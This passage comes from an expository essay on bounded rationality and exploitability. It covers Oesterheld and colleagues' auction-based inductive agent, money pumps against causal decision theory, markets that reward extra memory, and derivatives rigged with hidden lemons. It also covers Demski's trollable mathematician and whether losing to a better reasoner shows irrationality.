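2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it infinitely often by taking the option it recommended. The hypothesis's record on those tests, meaning the total rewards minus the total promises, must also fall without limit.

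An agent could easily meet either requirement alone. It could avoid overestimating by always estimating zero, or avoid having to test any hypothesis by always estimating £1. To meet both, it must earn at least as much as any reliable hypothesis promises.

The promises are necessary because rewards alone can mislead the agent about which policy is better. Suppose the agent chooses among sums of money, and one policy is to take the largest. If the agent tried this policy only on days when every sum was small, the policy would look worse than one that picked badly among large sums. Comparing each reward with that day's promise removes the bias.

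### A run with digits of π

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent, which holds an auction among its hypotheses each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and announces the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

Suppose the agent chooses each round between a sure sum and a bet that pays £1 if a distant binary digit of π is a 1. Three hypotheses start with £1 each. The first two recommend the bet, with the first promising 90 pence and the second 45 pence. The third recommends the sure sum and promises exactly that amount.

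| Round | Sure sum | Bids of the three hypotheses | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0.30 | 0.90, 0.45, 0.30 | digit | £0 |
| 2 | £0.30 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.30 | digit | £1 |
| 3 | £0.60 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.60 | sure sum | £0.60 |
| 4 | £0.30 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.30 | digit | £0 |
| 5 | £0.60 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.60 | sure sum | £0.60 |

The first hypothesis loses 90 pence in round 1 and can then bid only 10. After that, the agent takes the digit when the sure sum is 30 pence and refuses it when the sure sum is 60, which is the best policy if the digits are as unpredictable as coin tosses. If the first digit had been a 1, the first hypothesis would have won the next auction too, but because it loses an average of 40 pence per test, it would soon have run short of money.

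In the full construction, the hypotheses start with nothing and receive an allowance. In one version, hypothesis i gets £1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so the agent never stops testing it, and a good hypothesis can recover from bad luck. But all the hypotheses together receive less than £1.65/n in round n, and the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards by more than the total allowance paid so far. After a million rounds that total is less than £24, or about 0.002 pence a round, and the average keeps shrinking towards zero as the rounds continue.

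### What the theory guarantees

The auction takes much less computation than a logical inductor because it only has to find the highest bid, not a stable list of prices. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to t² in round t, the agent needs only t² time multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

It can't do without that factor. If the agent ran within the hypotheses' own time limit, some hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend a different option from the one it was about to take, and promise £1. The agent would never test this hypothesis. (The proof assumes that the agent infinitely often has a choice of options and estimates less than £1.)

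Suppose that in every round a fast program can identify an option and a reward that the option is sure to pay. The hypothesis that recommends this option and promises this reward never promises too much, so its record never falls below zero. The agent's estimate can therefore fall below the promised reward only finitely many times. Since the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run, its average reward must be at least the average guaranteed reward. In the simplified adversarial offer, it learns to take the 50 pence almost every time.

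A similar result covers pseudorandom rewards. If an option's rewards average 50 pence and no selection rule can pick out a biased subset, the agent averages at least 50 pence in the long run. The proof uses hypotheses that promise slightly less than 50 pence. The agent's tests of these hypotheses also select a subset of the rewards, so the rewards must be unpredictable to a program with as much computing time as the agent, not just to one with as much as the hypotheses.

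Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, game theory's usual name for a result that many outcomes are stable. Two such agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself by always making the same move. Suppose they each earn 70 pence if both cooperate and 30 pence if both defect, while an agent who defects against a cooperator earns £1 and the cooperator earns nothing. Always defecting guarantees an agent at least 30 pence per round, and mutual cooperation earns it 70, so the two agents can settle into cooperating in nearly every round.

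A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises £1 doesn't upset this. Suppose each agent estimates 60 pence. In a small share of rounds, one agent tests such hypotheses while the other makes the move that is worst for the tester. The hypothesis then earns 30 pence per test, falling another 70 pence short of its promises.

The theorem allows cooperation but does not predict it, because it also allows a pattern in which one agent averages 31 pence and the other about 87. The criterion does not make an agent's estimates coherent either, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could.

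### What this means for money pumps

Oesterheld and colleagues interpret the result about guaranteed rewards as showing immunity to schemes for extracting money. If an agent can always refuse a trade and knows what refusing is worth, its average loss falls to zero however the exploiter varies the offers. They do not work through an example of a money pump, but their definitions imply several limits on this immunity.

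The losses before the agent learns can be enormous. Suppose refusing a swap is worth 50 pence and accepting it is worth 40. The first hypothesis on the list recommends accepting and promises 40 pence, the tenth recommends refusing and promises 50, and the others promise nothing. Because the first hypothesis delivers the 40 pence it promises, it keeps winning auctions until the tenth has collected 40 pence in allowance, which takes about 10¹⁷ rounds under the schedule above. A different schedule could give the tenth hypothesis its allowance sooner, but some other hypothesis would then get its allowance later.

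If the agent can't refuse, it has to find a pattern in the offers. Suppose it must accept one of two swaps each day, one that gains 10 pence and one that loses 10. If a fast program can tell them apart, the agent's average gain approaches 10 pence a day. This holds even if the pattern changes, as long as a fast program can compute the changes. But an exploiter with enough time to run the agent's program can predict its choice and make that swap the losing one. The agent then loses every day and still meets the criterion, because every hypothesis that predicted a gain has failed its tests.

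The agent also considers only the current round's reward. An exploiter could pay it 10 pence to sign a contract that obliges it to hand over £1 the next day. Signing gives the highest reward on the first day, and the contract forces the agent to pay on the second. The agent can lose 90 pence every two days forever without violating the criterion.

A seller can also exploit a learner's delay in reacting to a change. Suppose a buyer values an item at 50 pence and each day chooses between buying and not buying according to which has the higher total gain so far. The seller gives the item away for 100 days, which puts buying £50 ahead, and then charges £1. Each purchase now loses the buyer 50 pence, but the buyer takes another 100 days to use up the lead. The seller ends up with £100, the full value of the 200 items to the buyer. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) proves that a seller can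 collect nearly all the value from learners of this kind even when the buyer's value varies at random.

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always choosing the best single option. The buyer in this example has no regret, because never buying would also have earned nothing. But in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an exploiter can't win more than the value of the game plus the learner's regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) finds that an exploiter can win that maximum against a standard family of learning rules. Under these rules, regret per round shrinks to zero, so the exploiter's average winnings above the value of the game do too.

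Low regret can be a bad goal when rewards depend on the agent's own choice. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which option 1 pays ¼ + p/2 pounds, where p is the probability that the agent takes option 1, and option 2 pays p/4 pounds more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 75 pence and has a regret of 25 pence, while one that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 25 pence.

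### A seller who predicts the buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who profits by predicting a buyer's choice. The buyer may buy one of two closed boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and the buyer knows all this. Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25 percent chance of containing $3, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average.

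Causal decision theory, which judges an act by its expected effects, nevertheless recommends buying. A purchase today can't change what the seller did yesterday, so the buyer estimates how likely each box is to be full without treating the purchase as evidence. The seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box is full. The two probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least ½. That box seems worth at least $1.50. Evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence of what the seller predicted, recommends declining.

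The seller can turn this into a sure loss. On Monday, after making her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so causal decision theory recommends paying. The buyer would have lost nothing by refusing to pay on Monday and then not buying a box on Tuesday.

To avoid the objection that the exploiter uses facts the buyer lacks, Oesterheld and Conitzer let a third party make the prediction and fill the boxes, so the seller knows no more about their contents than the buyer does. The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate. With 55 percent accuracy and $2.10 in place of the $3, the chosen box is worth about 95 cents on average, while one box still seems to the buyer to be worth at least $1.05.

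Anyone with a deterministic computer program's code and enough time to run it can predict its choices perfectly. People are partly predictable too. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. An agent that satisfies bounded inductive rationality would learn to decline the boxes almost every time if it met the offer repeatedly, since declining is sure to cost nothing.

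Defenders of causal decision theory can reply that the buyer should toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the toss, the chosen box is full half the time and the buyer gains an average of 50 cents. But causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better-looking box. A seller who can see the coin could also empty both boxes whenever the buyer tosses it.

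In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz prefers a version of causal decision theory in which an act must still look best once the agent has decided on it. Buying either box fails this test, because deciding to buy one makes the other look better. Declining also fails, because deciding to decline suggests that both boxes are full. Schwarz recommends staying undecided, which is profitable if the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end. If she can, the theory gives no stable recommendation. Even then, Schwarz finds declining intuitively better than buying, but could accept the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options.

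Risk aversion might also lead the buyer to decline. Solomon (2025) examines a similar case in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, with a safe envelope containing $40 and two boxes that share $100 according to a prediction. A causal theory that gives less weight to uncertain gains can recommend the envelope. In one calculation, each box is worth 31.25 instead of 50, which is less than the envelope's 40.

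The same weighting, which squares the probability of the better outcome, makes a box in the adversarial offer worth only 75 cents if it has a 50 percent chance of containing $3, so the buyer declines. But a buyer who is sure of declining will think each box is probably full. If the buyer puts that probability at 87.5 percent, a box is worth about $2.30 and buying looks attractive again.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more stable fix, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the one that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under at least one distribution, so the buyer declines. Another proposal is that the buyer follow the plan it would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the 20-cent loss, but not the expected loss when the seller makes only Tuesday's offer.

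Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, objects to judging decision theories by who ends up richer. In the paper's example, a player sees a coin toss and announces "up" or "down". An opponent who has predicted the player's strategy then guesses how the coin landed. An evidential player says "up" after heads and "down" after tails, which reveals the result to the opponent, and earns 40 or 44, averaging 42. A player who follows one causal theory always says "up", so the opponent has to guess blindly. This player averages 127, mostly because a wrong guess after heads pays 400. But the evidential player only earns less than was possible, whereas the buyer of the boxes pays to enter a losing trade that the buyer could have refused.

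## Agents safe from weak exploiters and exposed to stronger ones

An agent that can resist one exploiter may be unable to resist another that is only slightly stronger. In the simplest example, the stronger exploiter has one more day of memory.

### A market that rewards one more day of memory

*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2018) studies traders who remember only the last m daily price changes. Each day a trader bets that the price will rise, bets that it will fall, or sits out. The trader gains 1 for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. The market is efficient relative to memory m if no strategy with that much memory has a positive average gain.

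Their market repeats blocks of m + 2 changes. The first m + 1 changes in each block are fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and the last is the product of the others. If m = 1, each block has three changes, and the four possible blocks are equally likely.

| First change | Second change | Third change |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

A trader who remembers only one change can't do better than chance. The first two changes in each block are fresh coin tosses. In the two blocks where the second change is +1, the third is +1 in one and −1 in the other. The same is true of the two blocks where the second is −1.

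A trader that remembers the last two changes can bet that the next one will equal their product. This bet always wins on the third day of a block. The trader doesn't know which day is the third, so it bets every day and wins half the time on the other two days. It gains 1 per block on average.

The same argument works for every m. Any m + 1 changes in a block are independent, so remembering the last m changes doesn't help predict the next one. But remembering m + 1 changes is enough to work out the last change in the block.

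The kind of memory a trader has matters as well as the amount. For m = 100, the market is safe from traders who look back 100 days, but it loses to a machine with only 203 internal states, too few to store even eight separate changes. The machine starts at the beginning of a block and tracks only its position in the block and the product of the changes so far, which is enough to win every bet on the last change.

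### Profits that weak traders create

Hasanhodzic and colleagues then let trades move prices by subtracting the trader's guess (+1, −1 or 0) from the change it was guessing, so a right guess shrinks the change and a wrong one enlarges it. Suppose the changes −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 repeat forever. After −1 and 1, the next change is −1 in two cases out of three, so the best strategy that remembers only the last two changes guesses −1. It guesses the first six changes correctly, which reduces them to zero, but it also guesses −1 before the 2, which becomes a 3.

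Weak traders can also create profits for stronger ones. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the weak trader remembers one change and the strong trader two. The market repeats these nine changes, where each letter is a fresh random sign in every block:

10a, 30a, 40b, ab, c, 20d, 30cd, 40e, −cde.

The weak trader can predict only the change after 10a, so it gains 1 per block. The strong trader can also predict 30cd from c and 20d, so it gains 2. It cannot predict the changes that follow 40b and 40e. In both places it remembers a change of size 30 followed by one of size 40, and nothing in its memory tells it which place it is in. The next change is the product of the two remembered signs after 40b, and minus that product after 40e.

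If the weak trader trades first, its correct bet turns 30a into 29a and leaves 30cd unchanged. The strong trader remembers a 29 in one case and a 30 in the other, so it can now tell them apart, and its gain rises from 2 to 4. If another strong trader had gone first, both changes would have shrunk to 29 and the gain would have stayed at 2.

Hasanhodzic and colleagues suggest this could help explain the arms race among quantitative trading firms. Their model is much simpler than a real market, since traders enter one after another, pay no costs, and measure success by correct guesses instead of money.

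### A slow trader against a logical inductor

A logical inductor is safe from polynomial-time traders, but a trader with more computing time may be able to exploit it. For example, the nth sentence could be "the 2ⁿth binary digit of π is a 1". The sentence is quick to write, but the known ways of finding the digit take at least about 2ⁿ steps.

1. Assume that no selection rule of the permitted kind can pick out a biased subset of these sentences. The price of the nth sentence on day n then converges to 50 pence, so from some day on it stays between 40 and 60.
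2. A trader that can take 4ⁿ steps on day n has time to compute the digit, at least once n is large. It buys one share if the digit is a 1 and sells one share if it is a 0.
3. It makes no other bet until the deductive process has settled this one.
4. It buys only true sentences and sells only false ones, so no settled bet loses money. An open bet may look lost in some world that remains, but that costs at most £1. The trader's net worth therefore never falls below −£1.
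5. Once the prices are between 40 and 60 pence, each bet gains at least 40 pence. The trader's net worth has no upper bound, so it exploits the inductor.

The argument needs the deductive process to settle every sentence eventually, and the trader needs enough time to know when each one has been settled. The trader can work out a safe date from the length of a proof that carries out the calculation. The limit of one open bet is also essential, because a trader that bet every day would win every bet, but its open bets would pile up, and all of them would be losses in some world not yet ruled out.

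Only the first step relies on an unproved assumption, and that assumption is strong. The selection rules can use the inductor's own prices, so the assumption also requires that those prices not reveal the digits. The sentence χ about its own price avoids this assumption, but a trader can profit from χ only if it has enough time to run the inductor.

The trader that computes digits of π may need much less time than the inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues' inductor spends its time running polynomial-time traders and searching for stable prices, and this work need not reveal any digits of π. If the assumption holds, an agent can lose to an exploiter that does less computing than the agent.

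The winnings may come very slowly. If the deductive process settled the nth sentence on day 2n, the trader could bet on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By day 1,000 it would have made ten bets, which would earn about £5 in total if the prices were already near 50 pence. If the nth sentence were settled on day 2ⁿ instead, the waits between bets would soon become astronomically long, as they did for the trader who bet on underpriced theorems.

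### How much stronger the exploiter must be

One extra day of memory was enough in the parity market. In repeated games, a far larger advantage can be worth almost nothing.

In matching pennies, two players each choose 0 or 1. The exploiter wins £1 from the agent if the choices match and loses £1 if they differ. Suppose each player uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move and the next state for each move the opponent might make. The players choose their automata in advance, possibly at random, and neither sees the other's choice.

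Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that as both automata grow, the value of a repeated zero-sum game converges to the value of a single round, even if one automaton's size is a polynomial in the other's. A single round of matching pennies has value zero, so for large n, an agent with n states can limit an exploiter with n³ states to winning almost nothing per round.

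By contrast, Neyman and Spencer (2008) report in *Complexity and Effective Prediction* that an exploiter with an exponential advantage, more than 2.001ⁿ states, wins nearly £1 per round, as if it could see each move in advance. They prove that its winnings do not drop suddenly just below 2ⁿ states, so with 1.999ⁿ states it wins only slightly less than £1 per round. They leave open how much it can win with smaller exponential advantages, such as 1.2ⁿ.

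*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) uses a counting argument to show that one automaton needs about 2ⁿ states to beat every n-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds. Some of these opponents repeat a string of n bits for as long as they keep losing. There are about 2ⁿ/n such strings, if rotations of a string count as one. To keep winning, the exploiter must settle into a loop that plays the same string. Each loop needs at least n states, and loops for different strings can't share any, so the exploiter needs about 2ⁿ states in total.

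Ben-Porath's exploiter goes through every possible n-state automaton, playing the best reply to each until it loses a round, then moving on to the next. For n = 10, this takes about 10²⁵ states. Makarov's exploiter considers only how the agent behaves while losing, since the rest of the agent's program doesn't matter if the exploiter keeps winning. By Makarov's bound, it needs fewer than a billion states for n = 10.

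The exploiter needs most of these states to find out which automaton the agent uses. An exploiter that already knows the automaton can beat it with n states, by copying it. One that knows everything except the starting state needs at most n² states. The parity market was easy to beat because the trader's strategy already contained the rule. A secret choice of automaton protects the agent just as a secret seed protects a pseudorandom generator.

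These results concern averages over an endless game. They also measure only the number of states, so an exploiter with enough states might still take too long to compute its next move.

### Derivatives that hide a trap

Someone who sets up a hard problem can profit from it without being able to solve it. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product without searching for them. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) describe a seller of financial derivatives who has a similar advantage.

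The seller owns loans in N classes, such as mortgages to similar borrowers in one state. Loans in a good class default half the time, while loans in a bad class, called a lemon, always default. Only the seller knows which classes are lemons. The seller divides the loans into M pools of D loans each and, for each pool, sells a derivative that pays a fixed sum unless defaults exceed a threshold.

For example, a pool of 10,000 good loans has about 5,000 defaults, with a standard deviation of 50. If the threshold is 5,150, the derivative fails to pay only about 0.1 percent of the time. If the seller replaces 600 loans with lemons, the pool averages 5,300 defaults and the derivative fails about 99.9 percent of the time. Lemons would do little harm if spread evenly over all the pools, as an honest seller would spread them, so a dishonest seller concentrates them in a few.

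A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect this without knowing which classes are lemons, by checking every group of classes to see whether some set of pools contains too many loans from that group. Such a concentration is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. But there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 classes out of 1,000, and no feasible shortcut is known for the general problem.

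Arora and colleagues measure the loss by how much the lemons reduce the expected payout. The table applies their formulas to n lemon classes, with ten times as many classes as pools and 10,000 loans in each pool. The figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they give only the rough size of each loss.

| What the buyer gets | Loss with honest pools | Loss with rigged pools |
|---|---|---|
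| The loans themselves | n | n |
| Derivatives that pay all or nothing | 0.1n | 3.2n |
| Derivatives that pay less as defaults pass the threshold | 0.001n | 0.03n |

With the all-or-nothing derivatives, a buyer who can't detect rigging may lose more than by buying the loans directly. The second kind of derivative is closer to what banks usually sell. Rigging makes the loss on it about 30 times larger, but that is still far smaller than the loss on the loans themselves. The worst case in the paper is an all-or-nothing derivative built from other derivatives, where rigging raises the loss from almost zero to N/4, about half the expected value of all the loans.

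The pools and classes form a network, with a link between a pool and a class whenever the pool contains a loan from that class. Rigging gives part of this network unusually many links. The result depends on Arora and colleagues' assumption that no polynomial-time program can tell a rigged network from an honest one noticeably better than chance. They assume this only when the numbers of lemon classes and rigged pools are somewhat larger than the square roots of N and M, respectively, and each rigged pool has roughly √D extra lemons. If m pools are rigged with d lemons each, (md²/n)² must also be much smaller than MD²/N.

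The assumption was nearly the strongest one consistent with the best algorithm known at the time, from *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010). A better algorithm would reduce how much a seller could hide, but not necessarily to zero.

The assumption seems to have survived so far, though nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (2023) gives some support by proving limits on one powerful family of algorithms. According to *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026), finding a hidden dense part is, for some sizes, at least as hard as finding a hidden clique (a group in which every pair is linked). *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) still treats the hardness of detecting smaller cliques as an open conjecture.

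Other support is weaker than it once looked. Researchers often predict that a problem is hard because simple tests based on low-degree polynomials fail on it. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) uses this approach to estimate the time needed to locate a hidden dense part, but the buyer only has to detect that the part exists, which can be easier. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a 2026 paper titled "The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false". A counterexample to the general conjecture makes such predictions less reliable, though it doesn't give buyers a way to detect rigged pools.

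*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) reports that sellers appear to have packed bad loans into derivatives without buyers' knowledge before the 2008 crisis. This is weak evidence that computational hardness protected the sellers. Arora and colleagues assume that every buyer can see the contents of every pool, and they acknowledge the actual market was less open. They also design derivatives that resist tampering in their simple model.

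The seller in this example needs no more computing power than the buyer. It profits because it knows which loans are bad and chooses where to put them.

### Choosing which proofs an agent sees

An adversary who controls information can also defeat an agent that reasons about mathematics. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski considers an adversary who shows an agent only true theorems but chooses their order. The agent has a computable probability distribution over the sentences of arithmetic, which obeys the truth-table rules and gives every theorem a probability above zero. The agent updates by conditioning on each theorem it sees. The adversary can move the agent's credence in an undecided sentence up or down almost at will.

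To lower the credence, the adversary looks for a theorem t that the agent considers at most 50 percent likely assuming x is true. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise, assuming x, the agent would give every theorem more than 50 percent and every refutable sentence less than 50 percent. A program could then separate the two by running the agent, and logicians have proved that no program can do this for arithmetic.

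The adversary now proves "if x, then t", which is a theorem because t is. Suppose the agent's credence in x was 0.5, made up of 0.2 for "x and t" and 0.3 for "x and not t". The new theorem rules out the second possibility, so the agent's credence in x falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Each theorem of this kind at least halves the odds of x, so ten of them bring the credence from 0.5 to below 0.001. The adversary can raise the credence again by doing the same to "not x".

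If the adversary also bets, it can buy shares in x for a penny, show the agent a few theorems, sell the shares for 99 pence and start again. It can keep the agent's credence rising and falling forever for some sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute.

The adversary needs some computing power, because it has to run the agent's program while it searches for suitable theorems. It also has to choose what the agent sees, because knowing the theorems would not be enough to cause the swings. An exploiter who had that control and already had the right list of theorems could cause the swings without computing anything. Demski hoped for a distribution where "successful trolls need more processing power than their targets", but thought such a result was unlikely.

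The classical rules for exploiters don't clearly cover this case. They exclude anyone who profits from foreseeing a change in the agent's credences, like the exploiter who knew that clouds would gather before the cricket. The adversary also foresees the changes, but it causes them, using theorems that the agent could in principle have derived. There may also be no adversary, and Demski worries more about agents that mislead themselves by working through proofs in an unfortunate order.

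Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a distribution, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists this kind of manipulation. Each sentence s has a fixed positive weight μ(s), and the weights add up to 1. The agent acts as if a random process draws sentences according to these weights and outputs them one at a time, skipping any that contradict earlier outputs by the truth-table rules. Its credence in x is the probability that the process will eventually output x.

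As long as the sentences announced so far don't rule out x, nature might announce it next, so the agent's credence in x can't fall below μ(x). For the same reason, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not x) while "not x" is still possible. If both weights are 0.001, the credence stays between 0.001 and 0.999 whatever theorems the adversary shows.

The credences also converge, and their limits depend only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on the order in which it announces them. The proof takes a finite set of sentences with nearly all the weight. The adversary can reveal only finitely many logical relations among these sentences. Once it has revealed the last of them, new theorems hardly affect the agent's credence in x, because the agent expects to see x or "not x" before nearly any sentence outside the set.

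This protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. The limits on μ don't stop an adversary from moving the agent's credence in any other undecided sentence below 1 percent or above 99 percent. Convergence ensures that the swings eventually stop, but not that they stop soon. The agent also never learns that somebody is choosing the theorems, so it keeps expecting the next sentence to be a random draw.

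Demski argues in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* that an agent of the original kind can't protect itself by learning the adversary's strategy. This seems a better defense because an agent that expected one-sided evidence could discount it. But if the agent's distribution remains both computable and coherent with the logical rules in question, it can't also predict well enough to become certain of every consistent pattern in what it sees.

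Logical inductors avoid the problem because they don't update by conditioning a fixed distribution. Their prices converge for any deductive process, even one that lists theorems in a misleading order, so any swings eventually stop, though not necessarily soon.

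## Whether losing to a better reasoner is irrational

Suppose an agent prices claim A at 90 pence and claim B at 30, although B follows from A by a proof of 100 easy steps. The agent has never found the proof. An exploiter who has found it sells the agent a share in A for 90 pence, buys a share in B from the agent for 30, and is 60 pence ahead. If A is true, so is B, and the share in B covers what the exploiter owes on A.

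By the classical standard this agent is incoherent. But it could have avoided the loss only by finding the proof, and every agent with limited computing power misses some proofs. One response is to make coherence relative to exploiters of similar ability. The argument for doing so is:

1. A sure loss shows a fault in an agent only if the agent could have foreseen it.
2. An agent with limited computing power cannot foresee a loss if finding it takes more computation than the agent has.
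3. Therefore, only losses that comparable exploiters could arrange show a fault.

If this is right, a logical inductor that loses to a trader with more computing time has done nothing wrong.

### Inside information

The usual case for requiring foresight is a comparison with inside information. The classical argument doesn't treat a loss to a bookmaker who has heard the result of a race as a sign of irrationality. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* describes the argument's exploiter as having no information about the world that the agent lacks. On the usual case, a loss to a bookmaker who has worked out a theorem that the agent hasn't should be excluded in the same way.

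The horse race does not settle whether losing to a better reasoner is irrational, because there are two possible reasons to excuse the losing bettor. One is that the bettor could not have foreseen the loss. The other is that the same credences would have made money if a different horse had won. A bet against a theorem could not have won, so someone who prefers the second reason can excuse the bettor and still blame the agent that missed the proof.

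A guaranteed loss does not always show that the agent was irrational. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the example of the American activist Stokely Carmichael, who later took the name Kwame Ture. Someone who doesn't know this might have credence 0.6 that Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and credence 0.4 that Ture was. An exploiter who knows that they were the same man can sell the agent a share in the first claim for 60 pence, buy one in the second for 40 pence, and keep the 20 pence difference. The agent is certain to lose because both claims are about the same man, but all it lacked was a piece of historical knowledge.

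Those who treat coherence as a matter of logic can agree with Pettigrew about the case of one man with two names, because logic alone doesn't show that both names are his. They disagree with Pettigrew only about truths that logic alone establishes.

### Foresight and comparable exploiters

It is also unclear what an agent with limited computing power can foresee. The agent with credence 0.5 in the long multiplication knows that the sentence is either certain or impossible. It therefore knows that anyone with a good enough calculator has a sure win against its price of 50 pence, but not which side of the bet wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point, that someone can have credence ½ in such a claim and know that ½ is not a fair price for it.

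Proofs are also easier to check than to find. In the example of A and B, the exploiter can ask the agent to price the 99 claims between them in the proof. The prices start at 90 pence and end at 30, so the price must fall by at least 0.6 pence at some step. The agent has enough computing power to recognize any such fall as a Dutch book. Before the exploiter asked, its only obstacle was not knowing which claims to look at. If it still doesn't correct its prices after seeing the steps, it can no longer excuse the loss as unforeseeable.

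The word "comparable" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean having the same computing power. But an agent with an hour to price a thousand claims can spend only 3.6 seconds on each, while an exploiter with an hour can spend all of it on one. The exploiter may also have started from the answer, by multiplying two primes and then offering bets on the factors of the product. Losing to such an exploiter hardly shows that the agent reasoned badly. "Comparable" could instead mean having worked out no more than the agent has, in which case the conclusion is close to the view Hacking defended in 1967.

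### Judging an agent by what it has worked out

Hacking replaced the logically possible worlds in the Dutch book argument with "personally" possible ones. A sentence is personally possible for someone who doesn't know that it is false. In Hacking's account, knowledge is not automatically closed under logic, so a person can know p, "if p then q" and the rule for combining them, yet not know q because they never combined them.

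Pettigrew shows what this standard requires as an agent learns. Suppose an agent prices £1 bets on A, B and C at 30, 30 and 20 pence, where C is the sentence "A or B". Until the agent notices C's structure, all eight combinations of true and false are personally possible, and no prices between zero and £1 are open to a Dutch book. Once it notices, only four combinations remain, and the bet on C must cost between 30 and 60 pence. At the current price of 20, an exploiter who knows only what the agent knows can make a sure profit by selling the agent the bet on A for 30 and buying the bet on C for 20. If the agent then learns that A and B can't both be true, the bet on C must cost exactly 60.

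On Hacking's view, the agent that missed the 100-step proof is not at fault. Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, objects that on this view the agent would not be at fault for missing a one-step proof either. If the agent is unaware of an incoherence, an exploiter who knows no more than the agent is unaware of it too. Hacking then requires only that agents not know they are incoherent, which lets each agent set its own standard.

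Pettigrew argues that Hacking's standard still has some force, because an agent can fail to act on what it has worked out. For instance, a logic teacher who has proved a formula many times has ruled out every world where it is false. If a lapse leaves the teacher with credence 0.5 in the formula, the teacher is irrational by that standard.

Pettigrew's other defense is that laziness can be irrational even where ignorance isn't. It uses I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, which compares deciding now with deciding after learning something. An agent should reason further whenever it expects the improvement in its decisions to be worth more than the effort. Suppose the agent must trade one share in the multiplication at 50 pence tomorrow, but may choose whether to buy or sell. If it guesses, it breaks even on average. If it does the multiplication first, it is sure to gain 50 pence, so it should do the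 multiplication if the effort costs less than that. An agent that misses a long proof is at fault only if it had reason to expect that a search would be worth the effort.

This answers Eells for proofs that cost almost nothing, but the agent's expected gain from checking depends on its own credences. Suppose it has credence 0.99 in a false sentence and faces the same choice at a price of 99 pence. Because it is so confident, it expects checking to gain it only about 2 pence. If checking costs 3 pence, it may skip the check that would have corrected its overconfidence, and someone can then sell it a worthless share for 99 pence.

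### Judging an agent by what it could infer

Eells would prefer a standard that depends on complexity. Rational agents would have to recognize simple logical facts but not very complicated ones, or rationality would come in degrees according to how much an agent recognizes. Eells doesn't construct a measure of these degrees. Under such a measure, the agent that missed the 100-step proof would be less rational than one that found it, but more rational than one that missed a two-step proof.

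Requiring a rational agent to respect only easy inferences does not draw the line, because the requirement extends to proofs of any length if the agent prices every claim along the way. Suppose the agent must never price a claim above anything that follows from it in one easy step, and a long proof leads from A to B. Then B's price must be at least as high as that of the claim before it, which must be at least as high as that of the one before that, and so on back to A. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring prove a version of this result for agents who have to accept every trivial consequence of what they accept. Allowing a small drop in price at each step avoids the problem, but the drops can add up to a large loss over a long proof.

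Skipper and Bjerring conclude that a theory should describe which conclusions an agent can reach by reasoning, not require the agent to have reached them already. They give each agent a list of inference rules and a number n, the most steps it can take. If B follows from A within n steps, an agent with credence 0.9 in A can reason its way to a credence of at least 0.9 in B. An agent with n = 50 can't be expected to reach B by the 100-step proof. An agent with n = 200 could have done so, but Skipper and Bjerring do not say that it should have. Someone who drew every conclusion within reach would fill their mind with trivialities, and Skipper and Bjerring think a formal theory shouldn't choose which conclusions are worth drawing. They allow that if "ought" implies "can", no agent has to draw conclusions beyond its reach. Pettigrew suggests combining their account, which describes how an agent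 reaches a conclusion, with Good's theorem, which determines when it should try.

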